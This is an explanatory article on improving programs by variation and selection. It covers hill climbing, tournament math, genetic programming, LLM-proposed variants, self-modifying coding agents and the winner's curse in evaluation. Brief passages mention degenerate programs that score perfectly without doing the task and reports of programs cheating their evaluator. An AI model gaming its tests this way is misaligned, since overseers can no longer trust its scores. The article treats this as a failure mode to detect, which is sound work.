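# Improving Programs by Selection: Hill Climbing, Tournaments and Their Failure Modes

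## Improving a program by changing it and keeping the better version

Variation and selection is a method of producing software in which a computer makes altered copies of a program, runs them, and keeps those that perform best. It requires a procedure for making the copies, a test that gives each copy a score, and a rule for choosing which copies survive, but no theory of why an alteration helps. Researchers have used it since the 1950s, mostly on small programs, and took much of their vocabulary from biological evolution. Interest has grown since language models became able to write the altered copies, because a program that can improve other programs may also be able to improve itself.

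### The basic loop

An altered copy of a program is a *variant*. The tests, benchmark or opponents that score it are the *evaluator*, and the score is the variant's *fitness*. The simplest search of this sort, *hill climbing*, holds only one program at a time:

```
current = starting program
repeat until the error is 0 or time runs out:
    variant = altered copy of current
    if error(variant) <= error(current):
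        current = variant
return current
```

The current program is the *incumbent*, and the variant being tested is the *challenger*. The line of code that compares them is the *acceptance rule*.

Suppose the search has to find a formula that matches `x*x + 1` on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The evaluator contains only the four correct answers. It adds up the absolute differences between a program's answers and the correct ones, so a lower total is better and 0 is perfect.

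| Program | Answers for 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| target | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0 |
| `x*x` | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 4 |
| `x + 1` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| `x*x + x` | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 4 |
| `x*x + 1` | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0 |

The search starts from `x*x`, which is 1 too low on each of the four inputs, for a total error of 4. The first variant, `x + 1`, is right on two inputs but 2 and 6 too low on the others, for a total of 8, so the search rejects it. The next, `x*x + x`, is off by 1, 0, 1 and 2, which also totals 4. When the search tries `x*x + 1`, it keeps that version because it is right on every input.

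The acceptance rule determines whether the search keeps a change that leaves the score the same. With the `<=` above, `x*x + x` replaces `x*x` despite the tie, and changing its last `x` to `1` then gives the answer. With a strict `<`, the search stays at `x*x` and has to add a whole new term to reach the answer. Accepting ties lets a search move among programs with equal scores and reach new starting points. It also lets in longer programs that are no better. Growth without a matching gain in fitness is called *bloat*.

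"Better" here means only "better according to this evaluator". If the evaluator had counted exactly right answers instead, `x + 1` would have scored 2, `x*x + x` would have scored 1 and `x*x` would have scored 0, so the search would have kept the variant it discarded. A program that only stored the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 10 would get a perfect score on either measure, but it would be a *degenerate solution*, one that scores well without doing the task. A *held-out test*, which checks the program on an input that wasn't used in the search, such as 4, would expose it.

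A score alone does not make the search efficient, either. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) pointed out that being able to pick the better of two trials gives no advantage over trying everything unless the search can also pick new trials that resemble the successful ones. Hill climbing does this by altering the incumbent instead of starting afresh. Minsky added that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, or there is no such thing as progress. Comparisons of error totals always meet this condition, but the results of games between programs may not.

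### Populations and tournaments

Hill climbing forgets everything except its incumbent. The main alternative keeps a population of programs and lets the better ones reproduce more often. In *tournament selection*, the search draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent:

```
population = N random programs
score every program
repeat for a set number of generations:
    repeat N times:
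        parent = best of k programs drawn at random
        child = altered copy of parent, or a mix of
                parent and a second tournament winner
        add child to the next population
    population = next population
    score every program
return the best program seen so far
```

The number k sets the *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly the search favours high scorers. With k = 1 the score has no influence, and as k grows the weaker programs lose nearly all chance of reproducing. The last line is there because a good program can otherwise be lost through bad luck in the draw. Some searches also keep an *archive* of earlier programs, including ones that were never the best, and can choose new parents from it.

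### Trees, mutation and crossover

A random change to ordinary program text usually produces something that will not run. The standard solution is to store the program as a tree. In `x*x + 1`, the plus sign is the root, with the multiplication on one branch and the number 1 on the other. Langdon, Poli and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic Programming*, call the operations inside the tree "functions" and the variables and constants at its tips "terminals". If every function accepts any value that a function or terminal can return, any branch can replace any other and the program will still run. The search alters the tree as data, then runs it as a program to score it.

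*Mutation* alters one program. Subtree mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new, randomly grown one. Point mutation swaps a single function or terminal for another that takes the same number of arguments. *Crossover* combines two programs by copying one parent and replacing one of its branches with a branch from the other. For example, replacing the `x` in `x + 1` with the whole of `x*x` produces `x*x + 1`. Hill climbing discarded `x + 1` after rejecting it, whereas a population might still have contained it.

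Most points in a typical tree are terminals, so a crossover that picked all points with equal probability would often just swap two terminals. John Koza, who developed the standard form of the method, therefore suggested picking functions 90% of the time, and Langdon and colleagues describe this setting as widely used.

The changes a search is allowed to make determine where it can get stuck. Suppose the functions are `+`, `-` and `*`, the terminals are `x` and `1`, and each change can replace only one item. From `x*x`, which has error 4, the search can then reach `x + x` (error 6), `x - x` (error 18), and `x*1` or `1*x` (error 12). All of these are worse, so `x*x` is a *local optimum*, a program that no single allowed change improves although better programs exist. If the search can replace a whole branch, `x*x` is no longer a local optimum.

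### When a language model writes the variants

A language model can replace mutation and crossover. The search sends the model the current program, often with the score and a description of the task, and uses the reply as the variant. The evaluator and the acceptance rule can stay the same.

Language models change the quality and cost of the proposals. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, argue that older systems had to search huge spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights, and that language models drastically reduce the number of changes worth considering. A model can also use information that random mutation has to ignore. A single total error does not show which line caused it, but Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, note that compiler messages and records of where a program crashed help to narrow down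 a fault.

When a large model writes the edits, the size of a step is no longer fixed in advance, since one edit may change a constant or reorganise the whole program. The program also doesn't have to be a tree in a small special-purpose language, which Langdon and colleagues describe as the usual material of the older method. But a call to a large model takes far more computation than a random mutation, so a given budget produces far fewer variants. A model shown the four inputs and outputs above would also very likely write `x*x + 1` at the first attempt, and selection would have contributed nothing. A high final score therefore does not measure how much the search contributed.

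### Three things that "improvement" can mean

The search in the example improved the formula but not the procedure that produced variants. Most program search is like this, even when its results are impressive. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to search over algorithms. Zhou and colleagues class this search as task solving because it improves the programs the system is asked to write, but not the agent that writes them.

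The same method can improve the generator of variants. One could try several mutation procedures, or several sets of instructions to a language model, and keep whichever led to the best formulas. This takes more computation, because scoring one generator means running a search with it, and probably several to average out luck. According to Ren and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that evolution should work on the learning procedures that generate solutions as well as on the solutions. They contrast this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which played differently as it gained experience while its learning method stayed fixed.

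The third case joins the two. A *coding agent* is a language model together with the prompts, tools and other code that let it read, write and run programs. Since much of the agent is itself code, it can edit that code and produce a new version of itself. This is *self-modification*, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a recent example. Zhou and colleagues write the adoption step as a formula. Let A(t) be the agent after t rounds and A′ the version it proposes:

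```
A(t+1) = A′     if the system accepts the candidate
A(t+1) = A(t)   otherwise
```

This is the acceptance rule of hill climbing with an agent in place of `x*x`. The hard part is deciding what should count as grounds for acceptance, which the formula leaves open. An agent that has fixed a fault in someone's software has shown that the fix works, but not that the note, tool or rewritten prompt it saved along the way will help with the next fault. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for the updated agent to be compared with a frozen copy of the old one, under matched conditions and on held-out tasks. For self-improvement to compound, the new version must also be better at making the next modification, which a benchmark of ordinary coding tasks measures only indirectly.

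### From Friedberg to language models

Alan Turing described the idea in 1950. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012) recount in *Genetic Programming* that he compared changes to a learning machine with mutations, and the judgment of the human experimenter with natural selection.

Richard M. Friedberg gave that role to the computer in *A Learning Machine*, whose first part appeared in 1958. The experiment simulated a very simple computer, named Herman, on an IBM 704. Its programs had 64 instructions, and a typical task was to compute the logical AND of two bits and store the result in a set place. Friedberg's procedure tried many programs and, for each of the 64 positions, came to favour the instruction that had most often accompanied success, rather than keeping whole programs.

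The machine learned some very simple tasks, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quotes Friedberg as saying, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about."

Minsky gave two reasons for the failure. The first was that in difficult problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. Performance is level almost everywhere, with cliffs in between, so a search that moves in small steps has no slope to follow. He thought this a more basic obstacle than local optima, because the search may never find a significant peak to get stuck on. The second reason was *credit assignment*. Instructions work in groups, so rewarding each one separately for the success of the whole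 program teaches the machine little.

The second part of *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) had already compared the machine with and without its scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky rejected this conclusion because even the improved machine did slightly worse than chance. He suspected that the improvements had worked only by making the search more random. The two results are compatible, since scoring can improve a machine that still does worse than blind guessing, but the comparison with guessing is the one that matters when choosing a method. Both sides agreed on one success, which came from splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order, and Minsky noted that this used no reward mechanism.

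Later work changed larger pieces of a program at a time. In the 1980s Nichael Cramer evolved a multiplication function using programs stored as trees. McDermott and O'Reilly credit Koza, whose book appeared in 1992, with founding the modern field of *genetic programming*. A user of Koza's method specifies the functions, terminals, fitness measure, run settings and when to stop. The computer then creates a random population of programs and breeds them, mainly by crossover. Koza kept mutation to a minimum to make clear that the method was not just random search. He tested the method on formula fitting, Boolean logic and simple robot control.

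Crossover may help with the credit problem because it moves a working group of instructions as a unit. Minsky mentioned biological crossing-over as a mechanism for keeping such groups together. But a branch that was useful in one program may be useless in another, and Langdon and colleagues cite work arguing that mutation alone sometimes does as well. Language models offer another way off plateaus, where small changes don't affect the score, because they can propose a large, coherent change. The plateaus remain, however, and an evaluator that returns only pass or fail still provides very little information for selection.

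### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish how fast a search must succeed, or that it will get stuck, but only for problems simple enough to analyse. Controlled experiments change one part of a search and hold the rest fixed, as Friedberg's group did when they removed the scoring. They are the best way to find out what causes a gain, though the test problems are usually much smaller than real software. Match records between an original program and its modified version show which one wins, but not whether either would do well against other opponents.

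Case reports of programs that cheated their evaluator prove that this can happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because nobody writes up the uneventful runs. Developers' reports on systems in use show what a search has achieved on work that matters, but the developers choose which results to publish and may never have tried a simpler method with the same budget. Logs of individual runs record when each improvement occurred and which earlier version it came from, so they can show whether later improvements came faster than earlier ones. However, each log covers only one run, and luck may account for much of the result.

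## Theory: how fast selection works and where it gets stuck

The mathematics of selection is close to exact if no new programs enter the population. It gives each program's chance of reproducing and the number of generations before copies of one program fill the population. Whether the search finds a better program also depends on how variants differ from their parents, and the proofs that account for this cover only small, artificial problems.

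### The odds in a tournament

Suppose N programs all have different scores, with the best ranked 1 and the worst ranked N. The search draws k of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The program ranked i wins if the search draws it at least once and draws nothing better.

There are N − i + 1 programs ranked i or worse, so the chance that all k draws come from this group is ((N − i + 1)/N)^k. That figure includes the cases in which every draw is worse than i, which have probability ((N − i)/N)^k. Subtracting them gives

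```
P(i wins) = ((N - i + 1)^k - (N - i)^k) / N^k
```

Xie and Zhang, in *Sampling Issues of Tournament Selection in Genetic Programming*, credit this formula to Thomas Bäck. With four programs and k = 2, the chances of being selected, from best program to worst, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

The search holds N tournaments of size k to fill the next generation. Let u be the fraction of the population that a program equals or beats, so u is 1 for the best program and 0.5 for the middle one. In a large population, a program wins about k·u^(k−1) tournaments on average. The best program therefore wins about k, while the middle program wins about one when k = 2 and 0.11 when k = 7. These are the usual sizes. According to the software manual page *Class TournamentSelection*, 2 is popular in genetic algorithms, which mostly evolve strings of symbols instead of programs, and Koza popularised 7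 in genetic programming.

*Selection intensity* is how far the parents' average score lies above the population's average, in standard deviations. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg modelled the winner of a tournament of size k as the largest of k random draws. If scores follow a normal distribution, the intensity is 0.56 for k = 2 and 1.35 for k = 7. In a population with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, the parents would average 65.6 for k = 2 and 73.5 for k = 7. Doubling k from 7 to 14 raises the intensity only to 1.70, so larger tournaments bring diminishing returns.

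Xie and Zhang object that program scores are often not normally distributed, and that a tournament uses only their ranking. The win probabilities do not depend on the shape of the distribution, so they are safer to rely on.

### How quickly one program takes over

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, asked how long the best program needs to fill the population if the search only copies programs and never alters them. Let q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best. A program from this share wins only if all k entrants come from it, so q becomes q^k in each generation. The count starts with a single copy of the best and stops when a single other program is left:

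```
start:                 q = 1 - 1/N
after t generations:   q = (1 - 1/N)^(k^t)
stop at q = 1/N:       k^t is about N ln N
takeover time:         t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln k
```

For 1,000 programs, this is about 13 generations at k = 2 and 4.5 at k = 7. Increasing the population to a million programs raises the k = 2 figure to only about 24 generations.

An older scheme chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores. Under that scheme, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 6,900 generations for the best program to take over a population of 1,000 whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selection weakens as the population improves, because the best program soon competes with others that score almost as well. A tournament uses only the rank of each score, so a small lead counts as much as a large one.

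The rule for discarding programs also creates selection pressure. The Genitor system adds one program at a time and deletes the current worst. Goldberg and Deb calculated that copies of its best program initially multiply by at least 2.7 per generation, even if it picks parents without regard to score. With a two-way tournament, they initially multiply by 2.

Goldberg and Deb warn against reading their takeover times as the time needed to find the best possible program. They suggest using them as a rough guide to how long a search can run before it has to rely mainly on mutation for anything new. Crossover between identical strings produces nothing new, and between identical trees it can only rearrange the branches of one program.

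For one toy problem, a formula predicts how long the search takes. The score is the number of 1s in a string of l bits, and the search uses crossover without mutation. *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* (Cantú-Paz) uses an earlier result that the population converges after about (π/2)·√l / I generations, where I is the selection intensity. For 500 bits, the formula gives 62 generations with tournaments of size k = 2 and 26 with k = 7. Experiments with 500-bit strings and several selection schemes, including two-way tournaments, supported the calculations. But the formula assumes a population large enough to reach the right answer, and Cantú-Paz notes that stronger selection needs larger populations.

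### What selection costs in variety

A program that wins no tournament leaves no offspring. If each generation holds N tournaments, where N is the population size, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N, where p is the program's chance of winning one tournament. In a large population this is about exp(−k·u^(k−1)), where k is the tournament size and u is the fraction of the population that the program beats. For the median program, the chance is 37% at k = 2 and 90% at k = 7.

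In *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, Motoki averaged this chance over the whole population and found that one round of selection leaves 43% of programs without offspring at k = 2 and 67% at k = 7. An earlier estimate by Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele put the loss at k = 2 at only 25% because it used the expected distribution of scores after selection, which leaves out good programs lost by chance. Motoki's simulations with a population of 50 gave 42.6%, close to the 43% from the new formula.

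| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wins for the best program | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Selection intensity (normal scores) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.35 |
| Takeover time, N = 1,000 | not defined | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Programs with no offspring | 37% | 43% | 67% |
| Chance that the best program has no offspring | 37% | 14% | 0.1% |

The column for k = 1 shows that even purely random selection loses more than a third of the programs in each round. These losses accumulate, and a finite population drifts towards uniformity by chance alone. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, point out that this drift can cause premature convergence when selection is weak, so low selection pressure does not by itself keep a population varied. Drift is faster in small populations.

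At k = 2, about 14% of programs never enter a tournament, and another 30% enter but never win. Xie and Zhang examined whether fairer sampling would help and found that preventing a program from entering the same tournament twice made almost no difference at common settings. They concluded that alternative sampling rules do little to change selection pressure.

These percentages count programs, so they don't measure how many distinct ideas survive. A lost program may have a near-duplicate that survives, while a single survivor may carry the only copy of a useful branch. Bad parts can also spread by accident. Goldberg and Deb describe this in an easy problem where each bit adds a fixed amount to the score. A string with the right values for the bits that matter most is copied often, and any wrong values in its minor bits are copied too. Mutation then has to restore the right values that the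 population has lost. The wait is reasonable for a single bit but grows exponentially with the number of bits that must be right together, which is one reason designers add ways to preserve variety.

### What the winners pass on

Choosing good parents helps only if their offspring inherit whatever made them good. Animal and plant breeders express this in the *breeder's equation*:

```
R = h² × S
```

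S is the *selection differential*, the gap between the average score of the chosen parents and that of the population they came from. R is the *response*, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The *heritability*, h², relates the two, and in the simplest case it is the slope of the line that predicts an offspring's score from the average of its parents' scores. In the example above, seven-way tournaments chose parents 13.5 points better than average. With a heritability of 0.4, their offspring would average 5.4 points more than the old population. With a heritability of zero, the next generation would average 60 points again, however strict the selection.

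Suppose a search tests 1,000 copies of one program, each on its own random sample of tasks. The scores will differ, and the tournaments will pick parents with scores well above average. The next generation will be no better, because the parents differed only in luck. When the programs do differ in quality, noise in the scores still lowers heritability.

Heritability also disappears if the search changes too much at once. A mutation that replaces a program's whole tree produces an unrelated program, so the parent's score is no help in predicting the offspring's. This is Minsky's point about trials that resemble the successful ones, and a researcher can measure it by scoring some parents and their offspring and checking whether the better parents have better offspring.

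The genetics textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* lists conditions that programs often violate. The relationship between parents' and offspring's values should be linear, since otherwise two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages. The population's average should also stay the same without selection. Random changes to a working program mostly damage it, so for program search one has to subtract the average damage from the inherited gain. A gain of 5.4 points through inheritance and a loss of 8 through mutation would lower the population's average by 2.6 points. The search could still succeed despite the lower average, because it needs only one excellent variant.

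According to the chapter, the equation is reliable mainly for the first few generations, before selection has changed the genetic variation that the equation depends on. In a program search with seven-way tournaments, that period may be very short.

### Local optima, plateaus and deception

Stronger selection cannot help at a local optimum or on a plateau, because no available variant there scores higher than its parent. *Deception* occurs when changes that lead away from the best program raise the score.

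A four-bit trap shows how deception leads to a local optimum. The string 1111 scores 5, and every other string scores its number of zeros.

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A hill climber that starts from 0110 and changes one bit at a time gains a point for each 1 it changes to 0. It stops at 0000, which scores 4, because changing any one bit lowers the score to 3. If the climber can flip each bit with probability 1/4, it can escape to the best string, 1111, only by flipping all four bits at once, which has a chance of (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256, on each try. Random guessing would find 1111 in 16 tries on average, so using the score makes this search slower than guessing.

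A population is misled in the same way. Among all 16 strings, those with a 0 in the first position average 2.5 points and those with a 1 average 2.125, and the same holds for the other positions. Only a string that already has all four 1s shows that they score well together.

Something similar happens with real expressions in the MAX problem, where a program must produce the largest possible number within a depth limit, using only addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5. At first, addition looks better, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 while 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Higher in the tree, multiplication gives more, since 4 × 4 is 16 while 4 + 4 is 8. With a depth limit of 5, a tree of additions alone can reach 16, while the best tree reaches 256.

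A tutorial by Langdon reports that selection removes multiplication in the early generations, including near the root, where the best tree needs it. The runs used crossover without mutation, so they could recover only if multiplication survived elsewhere in the population. Langdon could predict which runs would fail many generations later from the early statistical link between a program's score and its use of multiplication. The statistic comes from the geneticist George Price, who showed that a feature's frequency changes in proportion to the covariance between having that feature and leaving offspring. It therefore reflects what selection favors now, whether or not that helps later.

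The Santa Fe ant problem is a standard test with a rougher landscape. A program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of 89 food pellets, and its score is the number of pellets eaten. Langdon examined the shortest complete solutions, which have 11 items, and all the programs that differ from them by one item. None of these neighbours ate more than 36 pellets, and most ate fewer than 24. Selection will therefore usually discard a program that is one change away from a complete solution in favour of one that eats 50 pellets.

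Koza's genetic programming needed an estimated 450,000 program tests on this problem, and random sampling of 18-item programs needed 400,000. Selection therefore had no visible advantage over random sampling at a well-chosen program length, though random sampling of 500-item programs needed 4.7 million tests.

Selection also has no effect among programs with tied scores. If 90% of a population shares the top score, 48% of seven-way tournaments contain only tied programs, and the tournament picks its winner at random. Langdon observed an extreme case while evolving a 6-multiplexer, a circuit that uses two input bits to select one of four others. In some generations, every program had the same score.

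Long programs can produce plateaus for another reason. Langdon analysed random sequences of instructions on a very simple computer. An instruction such as AND loses information because several different inputs give the result 0. If later instructions can also overwrite the inputs, almost all sufficiently long programs return a constant. In the general case, the effect of changing one instruction on the output falls at least as fast as 1/length, where length is the number of instructions in the program.

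The four-bit trap disappears if one edit can replace all four bits, just as `x*x` stopped being a local optimum once the search could replace a whole branch. In ordinary software, changing the order of a function's arguments breaks the program until every call to that function has changed too. This is a trap for a search that edits one line at a time, but a search can avoid it by changing the function and all its calls in one edit.

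### Proved running times

A running-time theorem bounds the expected number of variants a search tests before it reaches the best program. Two problems, ORDER and MAJORITY, made such proofs possible for program trees. In both, each leaf of the tree is one of the variables x1 to xn or its opposite, and the only function joins branches without computing anything. In ORDER, a program earns a point for each variable that appears before its opposite when the leaves are read from left to right. In MAJORITY, it earns a point for each variable that appears at least once and at least as often as its opposite. The maximum score in both is n.

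Doerr, Kötzing and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, analysed a hill climber that makes random insertions, deletions and substitutions at the tips of its tree. When it breaks ties in favour of the smaller tree, the expected number of steps grows in proportion to T + n log n, where T is the size of the starting tree.

The n log n comes from waiting for the last few variables. Suppose the climber starts from an empty tree and makes one change per step, with insertion as one of three equally likely kinds. Each step inserts a particular missing variable with probability 1/3 × 1/(2n), or 1/(6n). With j variables missing, the average wait until one of them is inserted is 6n/j steps. Adding up these waits for n = 100 gives about 3,100 steps. Each variable adds a point to the score separately, so the climber never needs to make two correct changes at once.

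Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *On the Time and Space Complexity of Genetic Programming for Evolving Boolean Conjunctions*, studied the evolution of a program that actually computes something, a formula that is true only when n given inputs are all true. They proved that a simple hill climber can evolve this formula efficiently using AND as its only function.

They then added variables that the correct formula must leave out. A climber that accepts ties (`<=`) still efficiently finds a formula that fits all possible inputs, while one that demands strict improvement (`<`) may fail with high probability unless the search makes no substitutions. When the search could also use negated variables, the climbers did not fit all inputs, but their formulas had little error on new inputs.

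### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a limit on all searches of this kind in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

Three programs that can each score 0 or 1 are enough to check this. There are eight possible score tables. Whatever order a method tests the programs in, it finds its first 1 on the first test in four tables, on the second in two and on the third in one. In the remaining table, all three programs score 0. No rule for choosing the next program changes these counts, because over all eight tables the scores seen so far give no information about the rest.

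No selection scheme is therefore best for all conceivable problems, and a method's advantage on some problems must come from how well it matches them. Methods can still differ in how well they write software. Most of the score tables in the average are random noise, in which similar programs have unrelated scores. Some of the tables cannot occur at all when the score depends only on a program's answers. For instance, `x*x + 1` and `1 + x*x` always give the same answers, so no such evaluator can score one as perfect and the other as useless. The theorem also counts only distinct tests and leaves out the work of producing a variant, so a search that keeps generating programs it has already tested can do worse than the theorem's average.

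### The distance from real programs

The tournament formulas depend least on what the programs do, but they assume that every program has a different score. A suite of 20 pass-or-fail tests can produce only 21 different totals, so a population of 1,000 must contain many ties. Xie and Zhang note that when groups of programs share a score, selection between the groups can become stronger than the tournament size k suggests, and when nearly all programs have the same score, selection becomes almost random.

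Running-time proofs also require the probability of every change the search can make. These probabilities are easy to calculate when the search inserts one of 2n symbols at a random place. But a language model's edits depend on the whole program and the model's instructions, and nobody has a usable formula for their probabilities. The analysis of ORDER and MAJORITY also relies on parts that are scored separately, whereas one wrong line in ordinary software can make every test fail.

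Random programs are also a poor model of software because almost all of them are useless, while a search for better software usually starts from code that already works. Langdon's results on long programs describe typical random programs, and the programs close to working code may be much easier to search, or much harder. Langdon leaves open whether even the ant problem has the features of real programs, and observes that its time limit and a grid that wraps around at the edges give high scores to programs that do little to follow the trail.

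## Theory: deciding whether the modified version is better than the original

The purpose of replacing the current program is to do better on future tasks, but a score only measures how a program did on the tasks in the test. The strictest acceptance rule requires a proof that a change will help before allowing it. Practical systems instead rely on tests, which are easier to carry out but sometimes give the wrong answer.

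### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its initial software has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

```
expected utility of switching to the new program now
    >  expected utility of keeping the present program and searching on
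```

Utility is typically the total reward the machine will collect over its remaining lifetime, taking into account the resources spent on computation. When the proof searcher finds a proof that switching to the modified version would give higher utility, the machine switches to it.

The proof starts from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what actions cost, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond, what the initial software is, and how to calculate utility. If the environment is uncertain, the axioms give a set of possible probability distributions, and the proof concerns expected values.

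Hill climbing compares a variant only with the incumbent. A Gödel machine compares switching to a rewrite now with continuing to search, an option that includes every rewrite the present searcher might find later. It switches only if it can prove that switching has the higher expected utility. If its axioms are consistent, it cannot prove this when waiting for a better rewrite has the higher expected utility, and Schmidhuber calls the switch "globally optimal" in this sense. The proof must also account for all later rewrites that the switch makes possible. The machine can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one.

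This optimality depends on the machine's initial axioms, utility function and proof searcher. It does not guarantee that the machine will find the best program, or any improvement at all. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove from its axioms in the time available.

Some changes are easy to justify, such as Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. But suppose a coding agent proposes a new prompt that tells its language model to read the failing test before editing. Proving that the prompt is better would require axioms about the tasks users will bring and a derivation of how a network with billions of weights will respond to the new wording. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is obtaining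 the model and the proof, rather than uncertainty itself. A better theorem prover would help with the derivation but would not supply the missing facts about future tasks.

### Sampling error

Suppose an agent would pass 40% of all tasks of some kind, and the evaluator contains 60 of them, drawn at random. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

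```
one score:                          sqrt(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 6.3 points
difference of two separate scores:  sqrt(2) × 6.3        = 8.9 points
```

If the incumbent's true pass rate is 40% and the challenger's is 43%, the challenger will score higher only about 60% of the time. A challenger that is no better will score higher 46% of the time, which is below 50% mostly because the two sometimes tie.

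To detect a 3-point gain reliably, the test has to be much larger. Let the chance of accepting a useless change be 5% and the chance of accepting the real gain be 80%. These requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors:

```
runs per version = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.03)² ≈ 3,300
```

A 10-point gain needs only about 300, because the number of runs falls with the square of the gain.

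These scores have two sources of error: the choice of tasks and randomness in the program itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. A deterministic program gives the same answers every time, so repeating a test on the same tasks gives no new information, though the score may still misrepresent its performance on other tasks. A language-model agent may fail a task that it passed a minute earlier, and averaging several runs per task reduces this prediction noise.

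### The winner's curse

A search that tests many variants and keeps the highest scorer tends to pick one whose random error was in its favour, so the winner's score is biased upwards. The table shows the winner's expected score when every variant has a true pass rate of 40% and is tested on its own random set of 60 tasks.

| Variants tested | Expected score of the best | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
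| 1 | 40% | 0 points |
| 4 | 46.5% | 6.5 points |
| 16 | 51% | 11 points |
| 80 | 55% | 15 points |

The overstatement remains when the variants do differ. Suppose their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points:

```
spread of the measured scores:   sqrt(3² + 6.3²) = 7.0 points
measured lead of the best of 80: 2.43 × 7.0      = 17 points
share of that lead that is real: 3² / 7.0²       = 18%
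real lead:                       0.18 × 17       = 3.1 points
```

The winner appears to be 17 points better than the average variant but is actually only 3 points better. On average, the best variant in the batch would be 7 points better, but the test usually fails to identify it. This is the breeder's equation again, with the share of the lead that is real replacing heritability.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives these results and adds a correction. If all variants are tested on the same tasks, an easy set raises all their scores together. This shared error doesn't affect which variant wins, so the winner's curse comes only from errors that differ between variants.

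They also measured the effect by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. The search tried four rewrites at a time and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. In runs planned in advance, the final score on the selection tasks exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points when the search used 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The larger sets also led to better final instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Noisy evaluation of agents produces the same pattern. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) re-tested gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points and found changes between −3.2 and +0.4.

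### The lucky incumbent

Later challengers must beat the winner's inflated score. Suppose the incumbent's true pass rate is 40% but its recorded score is 55%. A challenger with a true pass rate of 45% has only about a 5% chance of scoring above 55% on 60 tasks, so the search will probably discard a real 5-point improvement.

Re-testing the incumbent on new tasks removes this obstacle. If both versions take a fresh test of 60 tasks, the better challenger wins about 68% of the time. The search should leave out the score that the incumbent was selected on, because it is biased. Averaging it with later scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since one result of 55% and four of 40% still average 43%.

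But the inflated score also kept useless changes out. A challenger no better than the incumbent has less than a 1% chance of beating the recorded 55%, but a 46% chance of beating a freshly tested incumbent. Hu and Tang found signs of this unintended protection. With 16 selection tasks, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points, while their model for fresh tests predicted 9.7. In the one setting where they drew new selection tasks for every round, the final gain did not rise. Re-testing therefore works best with an acceptance rule that requires more than a higher score.

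### Comparing both versions on the same tasks

The easiest way to improve the test is to give both versions the same tasks and compare their results task by task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Tasks that both pass or both fail then cancel out, so only the tasks where they disagree help show which version is better. If the versions disagree on a share q of the tasks and the true difference in their pass rates is d, the standard error of the measured difference over n tasks is sqrt((q − d²)/n).

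For q = 10%, d = 3 points and 60 tasks, this gives 4.1 points instead of 8.9. Detecting the 3-point gain takes about 680 tasks instead of 3,300. Pairing helps most when the challenger is a small edit of the incumbent and the two agree on nearly every task.

The significance test treats each task on which the versions disagree as a coin toss, because equally good versions are equally likely to win it. Suppose they disagree on six of 60 tasks and the challenger wins five of those six, which puts it 6.7 points ahead. Six coin tosses produce at least five heads 11% of the time, so this result fails a test at the 5% level. Winning all six would pass, because six tosses all land heads only 1.6% of the time.

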